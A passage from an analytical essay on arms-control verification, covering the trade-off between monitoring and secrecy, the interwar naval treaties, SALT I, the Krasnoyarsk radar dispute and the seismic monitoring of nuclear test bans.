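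Refusing inspections is also poor evidence of guilt. In the model, a builder without a deal stays closed even when the watcher already knows it is arming, because opening up would only strengthen the watcher. Coe and Vaynman think something similar happened in Iraq, which had given up its weapons but still obstructed inspectors to protect Saddam Hussein's regime.

How much an inspection reveals depends on what it has to cover and on the country being inspected. Checking a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium involves visiting a few large plants that work slowly. Checking a ban on turning that material into bombs would take inspectors to many military bases, because the work is small in scale, quick and easy to pass off as testing ordinary explosives. A secretive state whose army runs the factories has much more to lose from inspection than a state with a free press and privately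 owned factories, where inspectors learn little that newspapers have not already printed.

Coe and Vaynman tested the theory on Iraq, on the great powers between the world wars and on the Cold War. They found that states agreed mainly on weapons that outsiders could count, such as the battleships of the interwar naval treaties and the missile silos of SALT I. The three arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending an easier trade-off would have prevented.

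### Does the money matter at all?

Coe and Vaynman assume that monitoring is free, because it usually costs a negligible amount compared with arming or war. In their model, the drawback of monitoring is that it discloses information. They accept that monitoring could be expensive enough to prevent a deal but suspect that this is rare.

In *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), some of them former treaty negotiators, attribute the decision not to extend START in 2009 mainly to the cost of its verification. They also note that inspections disrupt work at the sites, and that routine inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention usually take place no more than three times in ten years. Still, Washington and Moscow replaced START with New START, which had less burdensome procedures. Cost influenced how much monitoring they accepted, but it did not stop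 them from agreeing. Cheaper inspections would probably allow more visits where a government already accepts inspectors, but change little where it does not.

Engineers have tried to reduce how much inspections disclose, mostly for nuclear warheads. A detector can record the neutrons and gamma rays that plutonium and enriched uranium emit, but a detailed reading may also reveal how the warhead is built. In one method, inspectors check whether a few measurements fall within agreed ranges. Narrow ranges reveal design information, but wide ones let a radioactive fake pass. In another method, a machine compares each warhead with a master copy and reports only whether they match. Both methods may need an "information barrier" that hides the raw data from the inspectors, and the inspectors need proof that the host has not rigged the machine. Money is a minor difficulty compared with getting both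 sides to trust the same equipment. According to Mayhew and colleagues, no treaty has yet used such a system.

A neutral inspectorate that reports only whether the builder is complying could avoid the problem if both sides trusted it. The builder has to believe that the watcher cannot infiltrate the inspectorate, and the watcher has to believe that the inspectorate would report a violation.

### Three tests for a new technology

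The same trade-off explains why a new monitoring tool can make agreements harder to reach. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* proposes three questions about any new technology:

1. How much does it add to what a state can see without permission? Improvements here help, because a rival would use them for spying whether or not there was a treaty.
2. If it needs permission, can its user control what it collects and prove this to the host? Vaynman calls this demonstrable control.
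3. Does it make concealment easier? Hiding violations makes agreements harder, while hiding legitimate secrets makes them easier, and the same trick often does both.

Small satellites improve monitoring because they photograph more ground more often. They are also plentiful, so checking a treaty no longer takes scarce satellite time away from other intelligence work. Demonstrable control hardly matters, since nothing enters the other country. The effect on concealment is mixed, because public knowledge of what satellites can see helps governments use decoys but may also convince them that hiding is pointless. Satellites can also make inspections more acceptable, because a government reveals less by letting inspectors visit a base whose location is already public. Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely overall.

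She is more pessimistic about artificial intelligence, though it would clearly help with unilateral monitoring, where analysts have more pictures than they can look at. Software could follow mobile missiles across thousands of images or pick a small nuclear test out of seismic records.

A state may refuse inexpensive monitoring by software because it is hard to show what the software can and cannot learn. Before an ordinary inspection, a host can cover a sensitive machine, but it has much less idea what a rival's software might infer by combining harmless details from many sources. The rival cannot easily reassure the host by showing it the software, which may serve other military purposes. Even the owner of a neural network may be unable to explain how it reaches its results.

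AI can also help with concealment. Vaynman describes researchers who made a classifier mistake a street sign for another object by putting stickers on it, and others who generated convincing satellite images of places that do not exist. A cheater might submit such images in its treaty declarations, which inspectors use as a baseline. The fake would not have to go undetected for long, because a few days of doubt could be enough in a dispute about troop movements.

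On balance, Vaynman expects AI to make agreements that rely on inspections less likely, though it may help those that rely on satellites. She admits that there is often too little evidence to tell which effect will be stronger. Image analysis has improved much since she wrote in 2021, which weakens her point about unreliable software and strengthens her point about unexpected inferences. She suggests that rivals develop monitoring tools jointly, as American and Soviet scientists sometimes did. Otherwise, cameras and human eyes may remain the standard tools, because everyone knows what they can detect.

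### Civilian look-alikes

Dual-use technology makes the trade-off worse in two ways, which political scientists call low distinguishability and high integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. When it is low, inspectors have to get closer, so verification requires more openness. Integration is how widely a technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy. When it is high, an inspector who comes to check one thing sees many others, so openness becomes dangerous at a lower level.

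Warships are closely integrated with the rest of the armed forces, but they are easy to distinguish from merchant ships, so states can often limit them without sending anyone aboard. Inspections are necessary for nuclear technology because the same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But nuclear plants are few and separate from the rest of the armed forces, so inspectors learn little about tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use international inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they did not raise wider military concerns.

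Anti-satellite weapons are hard to tell apart from peaceful spacecraft, and inspecting them can reveal military secrets. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over them three times between 1978 and 1989 without reaching an agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the talks to cover the American Space Shuttle. The United States insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspecting space systems could reveal too much about American forces. The end of détente also hurt the talks, although the two governments signed the INF Treaty, which included intrusive inspections, in 1987.

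Military AI may be an equally difficult case, because similar software can serve an army and a hospital and may spread through both. It may be easier to limit how states use such technology than what they own. Outsiders can often observe its use, but usually only after it has caused harm.

### Who decides what is enough?

The main objection to this account is that governments do not weigh transparency against security in such a detached way. Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argued that judging whether others are cooperating is itself a political problem. Politicians and officials use arguments about verification to get the security policy they already want. Opponents of a treaty can block it without attacking it openly by demanding more monitoring than the other side will accept.

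People disagree about how much verification is enough. SIPRI contrasted an American agency that called verification "the critical element" of arms control with a Soviet warning against carrying it to "absurd lengths". In *Wellen and Ford*, a published exchange on verification, the former State Department official Christopher Ford said that American conservatives tend to worry about verification more than liberals do, because they trust an adversary's good faith less. Better evidence may not settle these disagreements. SIPRI found that states and individuals tend to use evidence to reinforce what they already believe.

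Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics is difficult only because the trade-off is usually severe. Each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks, so the hawks always have an argument against an agreement. Coe and Vaynman add that even people who want nuclear superiority should prefer to have it at the lowest possible cost.

Monitoring that was both thorough and harmless would satisfy hawks who sincerely fear cheating, but not people who want the weapons or the tests themselves. Gallagher's history ends with the Reagan administration announcing that a complete nuclear test ban was not an American priority, even if it could be satisfactorily verified. In the model, such a government sees no surplus to share, so no improvement in monitoring will persuade it to sign.

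The severity of the trade-off is also partly a political judgement. Coe and Vaynman report that Soviet leaders accepted inspections for the INF Treaty partly because they had begun to suspect their own generals of using secrecy to hide waste and incompetence. They present this as a reassessment of the risks, but it fits Gallagher's argument just as well.

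## Weapons counted from outside: warships, missile silos and radars

States can avoid disputes over inspections by limiting only what they can monitor without permission. The great powers did this with battleships in 1922 and 1930, and the United States and the Soviet Union did it with missile launchers and missile defences in 1972. None of these treaties required countries to admit inspectors.

### Battleships

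After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were heading for a naval race that none of them wanted to pay for. At a conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, they agreed with France and Italy to limit the total tonnage of their capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty text published by Britain's foreign ministry, the FCDO, allowed 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun wider than 16 inches. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000.

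The treaty created no control body. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of arms agreements between the wars, found no sign that the negotiators had considered one. Navies relied on their attachés (officers posted to embassies), spies and newspapers. Coe and Vaynman report that Britain's Admiralty expected to hear "from one source or another" of any battleship under construction.

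A battleship took years to build, usually in an open yard, so observers had many chances to notice it. If they had only a one in ten chance of noticing a new hull in any month, and each month's chance were independent, the probability of noticing it over three years of construction would be 1 − 0.9³⁶, or about 98 per cent. Weak monitoring can therefore be enough to detect a weapon that is large and slow to build.

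Weight was harder to check because an observer on the quay could count a ship's guns but only guess at the thickness of its armour. The treaty counted standard displacement, the weight of a ship ready for war but without its fuel. The Admiralty accepted that small excesses would escape notice and considered them marginal.

Some navies cheated on tonnage, which outsiders could not measure well. Germany, which had accepted naval limits in a 1935 agreement with Britain, declared its battleship *Bismarck* at 35,000 tons, but the finished ship displaced more than 40,000. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* names Germany and Japan as the powers that cheated on their naval commitments. Researchers at the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded in 1968 that the signatories honoured the naval treaties, and that the evidence did not support the charge of oversized German battleships.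 The true weight of the *Bismarck* counts against that conclusion. But no signatory seems to have hidden a whole battleship while the limits were in force.

The most damaging suspicion concerned places that outsiders could not inspect. The Washington treaty banned new fortifications on the Pacific islands that Japan governed under a League of Nations mandate. Japan let in no naval observers and only a few civilians, and American officers became convinced that it was secretly building bases. Some who had scorned inspections began to want them. The 1968 researchers found nothing in Japanese records to support the suspicion, but it had helped persuade Americans that Japan would not keep its word on anything. Cheaper monitoring can produce more false alarms, but in this case the harm came from a lack of monitoring.

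### Cruisers

The Washington treaty placed few limits on smaller warships. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted it to have. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2018), the dispute became so heated that the delegates dropped every cap on the number and total tonnage of smaller warships. The treaty limited only the individual ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Navies soon adopted these limits as a standard design, the "treaty cruiser", and competition moved to heavy cruisers and submarines.

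This displacement of effort from battleships to cruisers was legal. Better monitoring would not have prevented it, because a 10,000-ton cruiser was almost as easy to notice as a battleship. The governments had not limited the number of cruisers because they could not agree on how many each needed.

Closing the gap took eight years. At a conference in Geneva in 1927, American delegates refused either to give up 10,000-ton cruisers or to grant Britain a larger cruiser tonnage than their own, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927). The London treaty of 1930 banned work on new capital ships until the end of 1936. It also capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the United States, Britain and Japan, but not those of France and Italy. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* gives the cruiser limits:

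| Country | Heavy cruisers (tons) | Light cruisers (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 180,000 | 143,500 |
| Britain | 146,800 | 192,200 |
| Japan | 108,400 | 100,450 |

The compromise gave the Americans more heavy cruisers and the British more light ones. More than 70 per cent of the three countries' warships were now under some limit.

The system ended in the mid-1930s, when Japan demanded parity and walked out of the next conference after Britain and the United States refused. Monitoring played little part in the collapse, because Japan left openly. In 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed a weaker treaty that required them to announce the tonnage, guns and speed of each new ship at least four months before laying the keel. They could exceed the treaty's limits if a country outside it did so.

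### The Freeze and the satellites

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. American negotiators asked for extensive on-site inspections, and the Soviet Union refused. American officials privately had doubts about the inspections too, because checking re-entry vehicles could have disclosed the design of American warheads.

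Eight years later the two governments signed a fairly similar deal without inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which met their model's condition that the limits be enforceable without cooperative monitoring. The timing needs some explaining, because the first successful American reconnaissance satellite, CORONA, flew in August 1960, well before the Freeze proposal.

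Confidence in the pictures came later. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* explains that the early satellites stayed up for about a day, and that their film could take several more days to reach analysts in Washington. CORONA photographed huge areas in little detail, and from 1963 a second satellite, GAMBIT, took close-ups of chosen sites. By 1968, American analysts were willing to state that the Soviet Union had started no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year, because CORONA would have shown them. A treaty monitor must be able to say that something is absent, which is much harder than reporting a missile site visible in a photograph.

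Satellites were probably only part of the reason. A freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union well behind in numbers, which gave it another reason to refuse, but by 1972 the two forces were roughly equal. Monitoring and the balance of forces had both changed, so this comparison cannot show which mattered more.

The 1972 SALT I agreements had two parts. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers (missile silos and submarine tubes) for five years. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two defended sites, later one, with 100 interceptor launchers per site. SALT I counted launchers, whereas the Freeze would have counted missiles, because satellites could reliably see silos but not how many missiles were in a warehouse.

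The need to monitor the treaty protected satellite funding. In spring 1969, to save money, the Nixon administration cancelled HEXAGON, a new satellite that would combine wide coverage with fine detail. Intelligence officials objected that the American proposals for the talks depended on its photographs, and Nixon reversed the decision. The agency that ran the satellites estimated that the most demanding treaty option would require launching HEXAGON and GAMBIT six times a year each instead of four, at an extra cost of $144 million. Its officers also worried that the negotiators expected too much of the pictures.

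### The rule against interference

Both 1972 agreements barred each side from interfering with the other's "national technical means" and from using deliberate concealment that impeded verification, though existing concealment practices could continue. These rules protected monitoring that needed no permission, a considerable change from 1960, when Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

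The Soviet Union at first called satellite photography illegal as well, but it dropped the objection in 1963 without explanation. SIPRI's *Technology and politics* suggests that Soviet leaders had realised how useful their own satellites would be. It probably helped that no US president publicly admitted to photographing the Soviet Union from orbit until Jimmy Carter did so in 1978.

Neither side wanted to define "national technical means". American officials feared that a list would reveal secret systems and leave unlisted ones unprotected, while Moscow did not want to recognise American listening posts in third countries. Secrecy also made it hard to show the public that the treaties were working. In May 1969 the head of NASA, Thomas Paine, had proposed an openly declared satellite solely to verify the treaty, but the government did not take up the idea.

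The rule worked better for photographs than for radio signals, because encrypting a signal is much easier than hiding a silo from a camera. Missiles send data, known as telemetry, to the ground during test flights, and each side listened to the other's. The Soviet Union began encrypting its telemetry in the mid-1970s, reportedly after learning from spies how much American satellites could overhear. SALT II, the 1979 treaty that the United States never ratified, allowed encryption except where it impeded verification. The two governments then disagreed about which encryption the treaty prohibited, and in 1984 President Reagan accused Moscow of violating it.

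### More warheads on each missile

A silo looks the same from orbit whether its missile carries one warhead or ten. By the late 1960s the United States was developing multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile's warheads each strike a separate target. Since SALT I counted only launchers, both sides could add warheads without breaking it. A country could replace 1,000 single-warhead missiles with three-warhead missiles like the American Minuteman III and have 3,000 warheads without building new silos.

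In 1969, American officials considered banning MIRV tests. In such a test, one rocket releases several objects, which outsiders can detect. But the American reconnaissance satellites that made the launcher limit possible also released several objects, because they dropped their film to Earth in capsules. CORONA and GAMBIT each had two capsules, and HEXAGON would have four. Colonel Lew Allen, an officer in the satellite programme, compared the time and place of release, the weight, the drag and the propulsion of capsules and warheads. He concluded that none of these features differed enough to define a verifiable ban.

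A ban faced obstacles besides verification. The United States led in the technology and had reason to keep its lead. One officer also warned that Congress would never pay for secret tests that broke a ban, while the Soviet Union faced no such restraint.

The extra warheads did not violate SALT I, so a record of compliance with the treaty would not show them. The American programme was under way before the talks began, so it would be too strong to say that the treaty caused them, but the freeze on launchers did make adding warheads the obvious way to expand an arsenal.

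Military effort also moved in other ways. The National Institute for Public Policy cites the American general William Odom, who concluded that Soviet leaders welcomed the ABM Treaty because it let them concentrate on offensive missiles. The institute's *Overselling and Underperforming*, which is hostile to arms control, adds that American officials presented SALT I to the Senate as a reason to fund nuclear modernisation in full. In 1978 the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* reported charges that Moscow had gone to the limit of what SALT I allowed. The agreements permitted much of what angered these critics, so better monitoring would only have documented it more fully.

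### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The ABM Treaty required each country to put new early-warning radars along its edge, because a large radar deep inside might help to guide interceptors. Such a radar would take five to seven years to build, longer than any other part of a nationwide defence, so American negotiators expected to have plenty of warning if the Soviet Union built one illegally. They also asked for a veto over large radars with other purposes, such as tracking satellites, and then for advance notice of them. The Soviet Union refused both requests, and the treaty did not limit such radars.

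The Siberian radar near Krasnoyarsk is the best-documented violation of these agreements, and the National Institute for Public Policy gives the most detailed account. Soviet leaders reportedly approved the radar in 1979. American estimates put the start of construction in 1981 or 1982, and American intelligence found the site in July 1983. The larger of its two buildings was eventually about 82 metres high and 150 metres long. Satellites had missed it for perhaps a year or more, either because coverage was too thin or because analysts had no reason to search that part of Siberia.

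The site was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and the radar faced north-east, across Soviet territory. Soviet officials said it would track objects in space, and that nobody could judge its purpose until it was running. But the radar was aimed at the horizon, and a space-tracking radar would point upward. Even critics of Reagan's policy found the explanation unconvincing.

The United States raised the matter within months in the treaty's consultative commission, without result. From 1985, ministers and leaders took over the talks. The Soviet side offered to stop construction if the United States stopped work on its own radars in Greenland and Britain, and later to remove the equipment if both sides promised not to leave the treaty. In September 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed turning the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted each time on demolition.

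In September 1989, more than six years after the radar's discovery, Gorbachev agreed without conditions to dismantle it. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called the radar a "clear violation". In 1992 the United States agreed in principle that Russia could turn the remains into a furniture factory. Demolition was slow, and in February 1993 five of the larger building's nineteen storeys were still standing.

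Faster detection would probably have made little difference. Former Soviet officials have said that they chose the site because the legal alternative, near Norilsk in the far north, was on permafrost, where building would have been difficult and expensive. They expected the Americans to find the radar soon but to dismiss the violation as a technicality, so they thought they could keep it.

For years the United States imposed no penalty specifically for the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, which gave Soviet leaders little reason to expect one. In 1986 Reagan ended an informal policy of keeping to the SALT II limits, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general. In March 1987 he told Congress that compliance was essential before any new agreement, yet he signed the INF Treaty nine months later with the radar still standing. The United States then made resolving the radar dispute a condition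 for the next treaty, START, and relaxed that condition only after Moscow had promised to demolish the radar.

A visit to the site by members of Congress in 1987 did not settle the dispute either. They thought the radar unsuitable for tracking satellites or guiding interceptors, and concluded that it was an early-warning radar, but too unfinished to count as a violation yet. The CIA also judged its main purpose to be early warning, while Pentagon officials suspected that it was part of a nationwide defence. Podvig and Woolf doubt that it had much military value. They also note that the accusation helped the Reagan administration defend its own missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which was incompatible with the same treaty.

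The National Institute for Public Policy credits the outcome to persistent American pressure and Gorbachev's wish for better relations, and acknowledges that an earlier Soviet government might have held out longer. Detection mattered mainly because it came before the radar was finished. The United States could safely spend six years arguing over a radar that never entered service, but it would have had much less time to argue over a weapon that took weeks to build.

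### Limits on what states could already see

The 1968 researchers found no meaningful relationship between the strength of supervision and compliance in the agreements of 1919 to 1939. Agreements with elaborate inspections, above all the Versailles treaty, were violated more than the naval treaties, which had no inspections. The researchers attributed this to how the agreements were made, since the victors had imposed Versailles on Germany while the naval powers had negotiated their treaties. Governments also demand inspectors where they expect cheating, so the comparison cannot show that inspections are useless.

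The cases in this section have a similar bias. Governments agreed to limit battleships and silos partly because they could see them. Between the wars they also discussed limits on aircraft and armies but never agreed on any. Civilian factories could switch to making bombers, and the British noted "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation". Inspectors might have solved this, but Britain refused them because it feared revealing how few supplies it had. As a result, there is no compliance record for the weapons that were hardest to monitor.

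Some of the limits were also easy to meet. The American fleet stayed below its treaty limits for years because Congress and the public did not want to pay for more ships. The only American missile defence site allowed by the ABM Treaty, at Grand Forks in North Dakota, became fully operational on 1 October 1975, and Congress voted to close it the next day.

There are too few treaties, most of them negotiated by the same handful of governments, to calculate how much compliance unilateral monitoring produced. Monitoring more clearly helped states agree on limits and influenced where they expanded afterwards. The cases provide the least evidence about limits that a government badly wants to break. Japan came closest to this in the 1930s, and it left the naval treaties instead of building a secret fleet.

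## Nuclear testing under treaties and voluntary moratoria

Nuclear testing is a better case than battleships, silos or radars for separating the effect of a binding treaty from the effect of easy monitoring. Battleships, silos and radars differ in so many ways that it is impossible to separate these effects by comparing their histories. Since 1958, governments have made several kinds of promise about nuclear testing, and outsiders have checked them with much the same tools, mainly seismometers, which record ground movements. The comparison is still far from perfect, because seismometers improved a great deal over those decades and the Cold War ended partway through.

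In the table, a kiloton is the energy released by a thousand tonnes of TNT.

| Promise | Legal status | What it rules out | How visible a secret breach would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium of 1958–61 | Non-binding pledges | All tests | Obvious above ground, doubtful for small tests below it |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | In force | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Obvious |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty, 1974 | Signed, but unratified until 1990 | Underground tests above 150 kilotons | The test obvious, its exact size uncertain |
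| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Signed by 187 states, not in force | All nuclear explosions | Clear down to about 0.5 kilotons |
| National moratoria since the 1990s | Voluntary | Explosive tests, with some dispute over tiny ones | Clear down to about 0.5 kilotons |

### A pause that ended in the open

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty requiring it, while their diplomats negotiated a full ban in Geneva. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice before doing so. France, which had made no such pledge, tested its first bomb in February 1960.

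The pause ended during a crisis over Berlin. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and on 1 September it exploded a device in the atmosphere. The series that followed included the largest nuclear explosion ever, of about 50,000 kilotons. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks after the first Soviet test.

The negotiators had worried mostly about secret underground tests, but the Soviet government ended the moratorium publicly, so better seismometers would not have saved it. A test series as large as the one that followed takes months to prepare, so Soviet scientists had almost certainly been getting ready while the moratorium still held, which it did not forbid.

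### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the governments were again discussing a ban on all tests, but the Soviet offer of three on-site inspections a year still fell short of the seven that Washington wanted. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording. According to Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026), both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist.

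The doubt existed because a small explosion can resemble an earthquake. An underground explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so it mostly produces compressional waves, which travel through the earth as sound travels through air. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which also produces strong shear waves that shake the ground from side to side. Analysts compare the strength of the two kinds of wave and estimate the event's depth, since many earthquakes start far deeper than anyone can drill. When dozens of stations record a large event, analysts can usually tell which it was. A small event may rise above the background noise at only one or two stations, and with so few recordings, some earthquakes look like explosions.

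Supporters and opponents of a full ban also argued about muffling, since physicists knew that an explosion inside a large underground cavity would send out a weaker signal. How much this would help a real violator depended on uncertain assumptions about geology, construction and leaks of radioactive material. Opponents stressed the assumptions that favoured the cheater and said that any remaining possibility of cheating ruled out a ban, while supporters stressed how difficult the scheme would be and the consequences of getting caught. Both sides made technical claims, but as Daley points out, neither side's standard followed from the science alone.

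The two sides did not trust each other's data either. In 1960 Soviet engineers set off 660 tonnes of chemical explosive underground in Kyrgyzstan, and the Soviet delegation reported that the signal matched a five-kiloton nuclear test in Nevada. The American physicist Albert Latter refused to accept this without supporting details. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, find the Soviet report understandable in hindsight, because an explosion of a given size produces a stronger signal in much of Central Asia than in Nevada. This difference in signal strength caused a much larger dispute in the 1980s.

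The treaty of August 1963 did not ban underground tests, so testing moved underground. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2025), only 100 of the 928 American tests in Nevada took place in the atmosphere. The move underground was legal and ended most fallout, but it did little to slow weapons development.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no clear violation of any test-ban treaty. American officials took a stricter view of the 1963 treaty, which also forbids underground tests that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. Ford (2020), in *Russian Arms Control Compliance*, recalls that Washington accused the Soviet Union in 1990 and 1991 of letting radioactive material escape. But leaks from underground tests are very different from secret tests in the open air, and nobody has shown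 that a party to the treaty conducted one of those.

France and China did not join the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty and kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Their tests were as easy to detect as other countries', so visibility alone did not stop atmospheric testing. The governments that signed had already decided they could do without atmospheric tests.

### The 150-kiloton dispute

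In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) describes how the two governments arrived at that number. The US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon went to Moscow with a proposal for 100. The defence secretary, James Schlesinger, insisted on at least 150, and Henry Kissinger raised the offer before the Soviets had replied.

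Seismic stations abroad could have monitored any of the three limits. The two countries probably chose the highest because it disrupted the American weapons programme least. The treaty did not take effect until 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads first. The director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory testified in 1987 that the United States had used the interval to collect the data it needed for its new warheads, and that it assumed the Soviet Union had done the same.

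Nobody could miss an explosion of 150 kilotons. The difficulty was telling 150 from 200. To estimate a yield, seismologists measure the first compressional waves at many stations, convert each measurement into a magnitude and take the average. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, using a formula fitted to earlier tests of known size. Khalturin and colleagues give the usual formulas for the main American and Soviet sites, where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is to base 10:

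- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

The formulas differ because hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs part of the seismic waves, while the rock beneath Semipalatinsk lets more of them through. For a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.1, the Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.69, or about 490 kilotons, more than three times the limit. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log Y = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, or about 160 kilotons.

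A seismic estimate of 160 kilotons is not good evidence that a test violated the 150-kiloton limit. At Semipalatinsk, an error of 0.1 in the magnitude changes the estimated yield by about a third, so a test of exactly 150 kilotons could easily be estimated at 110 or 200. The negotiators also allowed each side one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, because designers cannot predict a yield exactly.

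American scientists had known since the mid-1960s that they needed to correct yield estimates for differences in rock between test sites. The 1965 LONGSHOT test on an Alaskan island had a yield of 80 kilotons, but the formula used for Nevada tests gave 300. The argument in the 1980s was about the size of the correction. From 1984 the Reagan administration reported "likely" Soviet violations of the 150-kiloton limit. Evernden and Marsh (1987) traced the charges to a correction that was too small. Van der Vink and Paine concluded that, with the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but no more than random scatter would produce if every test had complied.

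The treaty required both countries, once they had ratified it, to exchange the yields of two tests from each distinct geological area, so that each could calibrate its formula. The United States did not ratify, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The exchange therefore did not happen until June 1988, and the doubt remained in the meantime.

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union ran a joint experiment in which each let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. The scientists used seismometers and also placed a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed of the crushing gave an estimate of the yield that did not depend on seismology. Ford, a State Department official who was otherwise sharply critical of Moscow's record, wrote in 2020 that the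 joint work "put this concern to rest" and showed that the Soviets had not been cheating.

Washington applied a poor correction to accurate seismic readings and, as a result, accused the Soviet Union for several years of a violation that had not happened. Both countries continued to observe the treaty. Between 1976 and the treaty's ratification in 1990, the United States conducted about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278.

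Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to continue testing and used the uncertainty to delay a complete ban. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that campaigned against testing, so he was not neutral about the administrations' motives. However, he and Ford agree on whether the Soviet Union had cheated.

### Moratoria and a ban that is not in force

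In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own and offered to make the pause permanent if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined, and Soviet tests resumed in February 1987. Even with the pause, the Soviet Union conducted 61 explosions from 1984 to 1987, nearly as many as the 62 by the United States.

The lasting pauses began a few years later, and monitoring had little to do with them. In 1989 two Soviet tests released radioactive material, and the protests that followed helped close the Semipalatinsk site. The Soviet Union conducted its last test in the Arctic in October 1990, a year before Mikhail Gorbachev declared a moratorium. Congress imposed one on the United States in 1992. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*, Britain last tested in 1991, and France and China stopped in 1996. The restraint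 was provisional at first. In February 1992 Boris Yeltsin quietly ordered preparations for two to four Russian tests in case the moratorium ended.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 was meant to make the pause in testing permanent, but it cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it. Nine of them have not ratified it or have withdrawn their ratification: the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Iran, Israel and Egypt. According to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), 179 states have ratified the treaty. The article also reports more than 2,000 tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, a contrast the treaty's supporters often cite.

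American opponents of the treaty expected monitoring to make cheating worse. In *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation days before the Senate rejected the treaty 51 to 48, Spring (1999) argued that small underground tests were too hard to detect. He expected people to assume that an elaborate monitoring system caught all cheaters, and so to believe wrongly that nobody was cheating. He thought this worse than having no verification system, as with the treaty on biological weapons, which misleads nobody. He also noted that Russia and China could veto any punishment in the UN Security Council.

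Spring was right that the smallest tests would be the problem. But the monitoring does not seem to have made American officials complacent. Since 2019 they have accused Russia of conducting small tests, without any supporting finding from the international monitoring network.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna runs that network, although the treaty is not in force. The network has 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337. Besides seismometers, they include instruments that detect sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, and others that sample the air for radioactive material.

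Mining blasts interfere less with seismic monitoring of nuclear tests than at first seemed likely. In the early 1990s the United States, Russia, China and other countries used about five million tonnes of chemical explosive a year. If every blast had produced as strong a signal as a well-placed nuclear explosion of the same size, there would have been hundreds of events a year above magnitude 4.5 and thousands more between 3.5 and 4.5. Khalturin and colleagues found that the real numbers were about a hundred times smaller, largely because mines set off many small charges in sequence.

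The monitoring network of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was smaller than a kiloton. Those six are more than half of all known tests since the treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan conducted the others in 1998. None of the three countries had signed the treaty, and all three announced their tests. Detection could not deter them because they tested partly to show that they had nuclear weapons.

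The 1998 tests also ended the legal ban on American testing. The 1992 law prohibited US tests after September 1996 until another country conducted one. Successive presidents continued the moratorium anyway.

### The accusation about 22 June 2020

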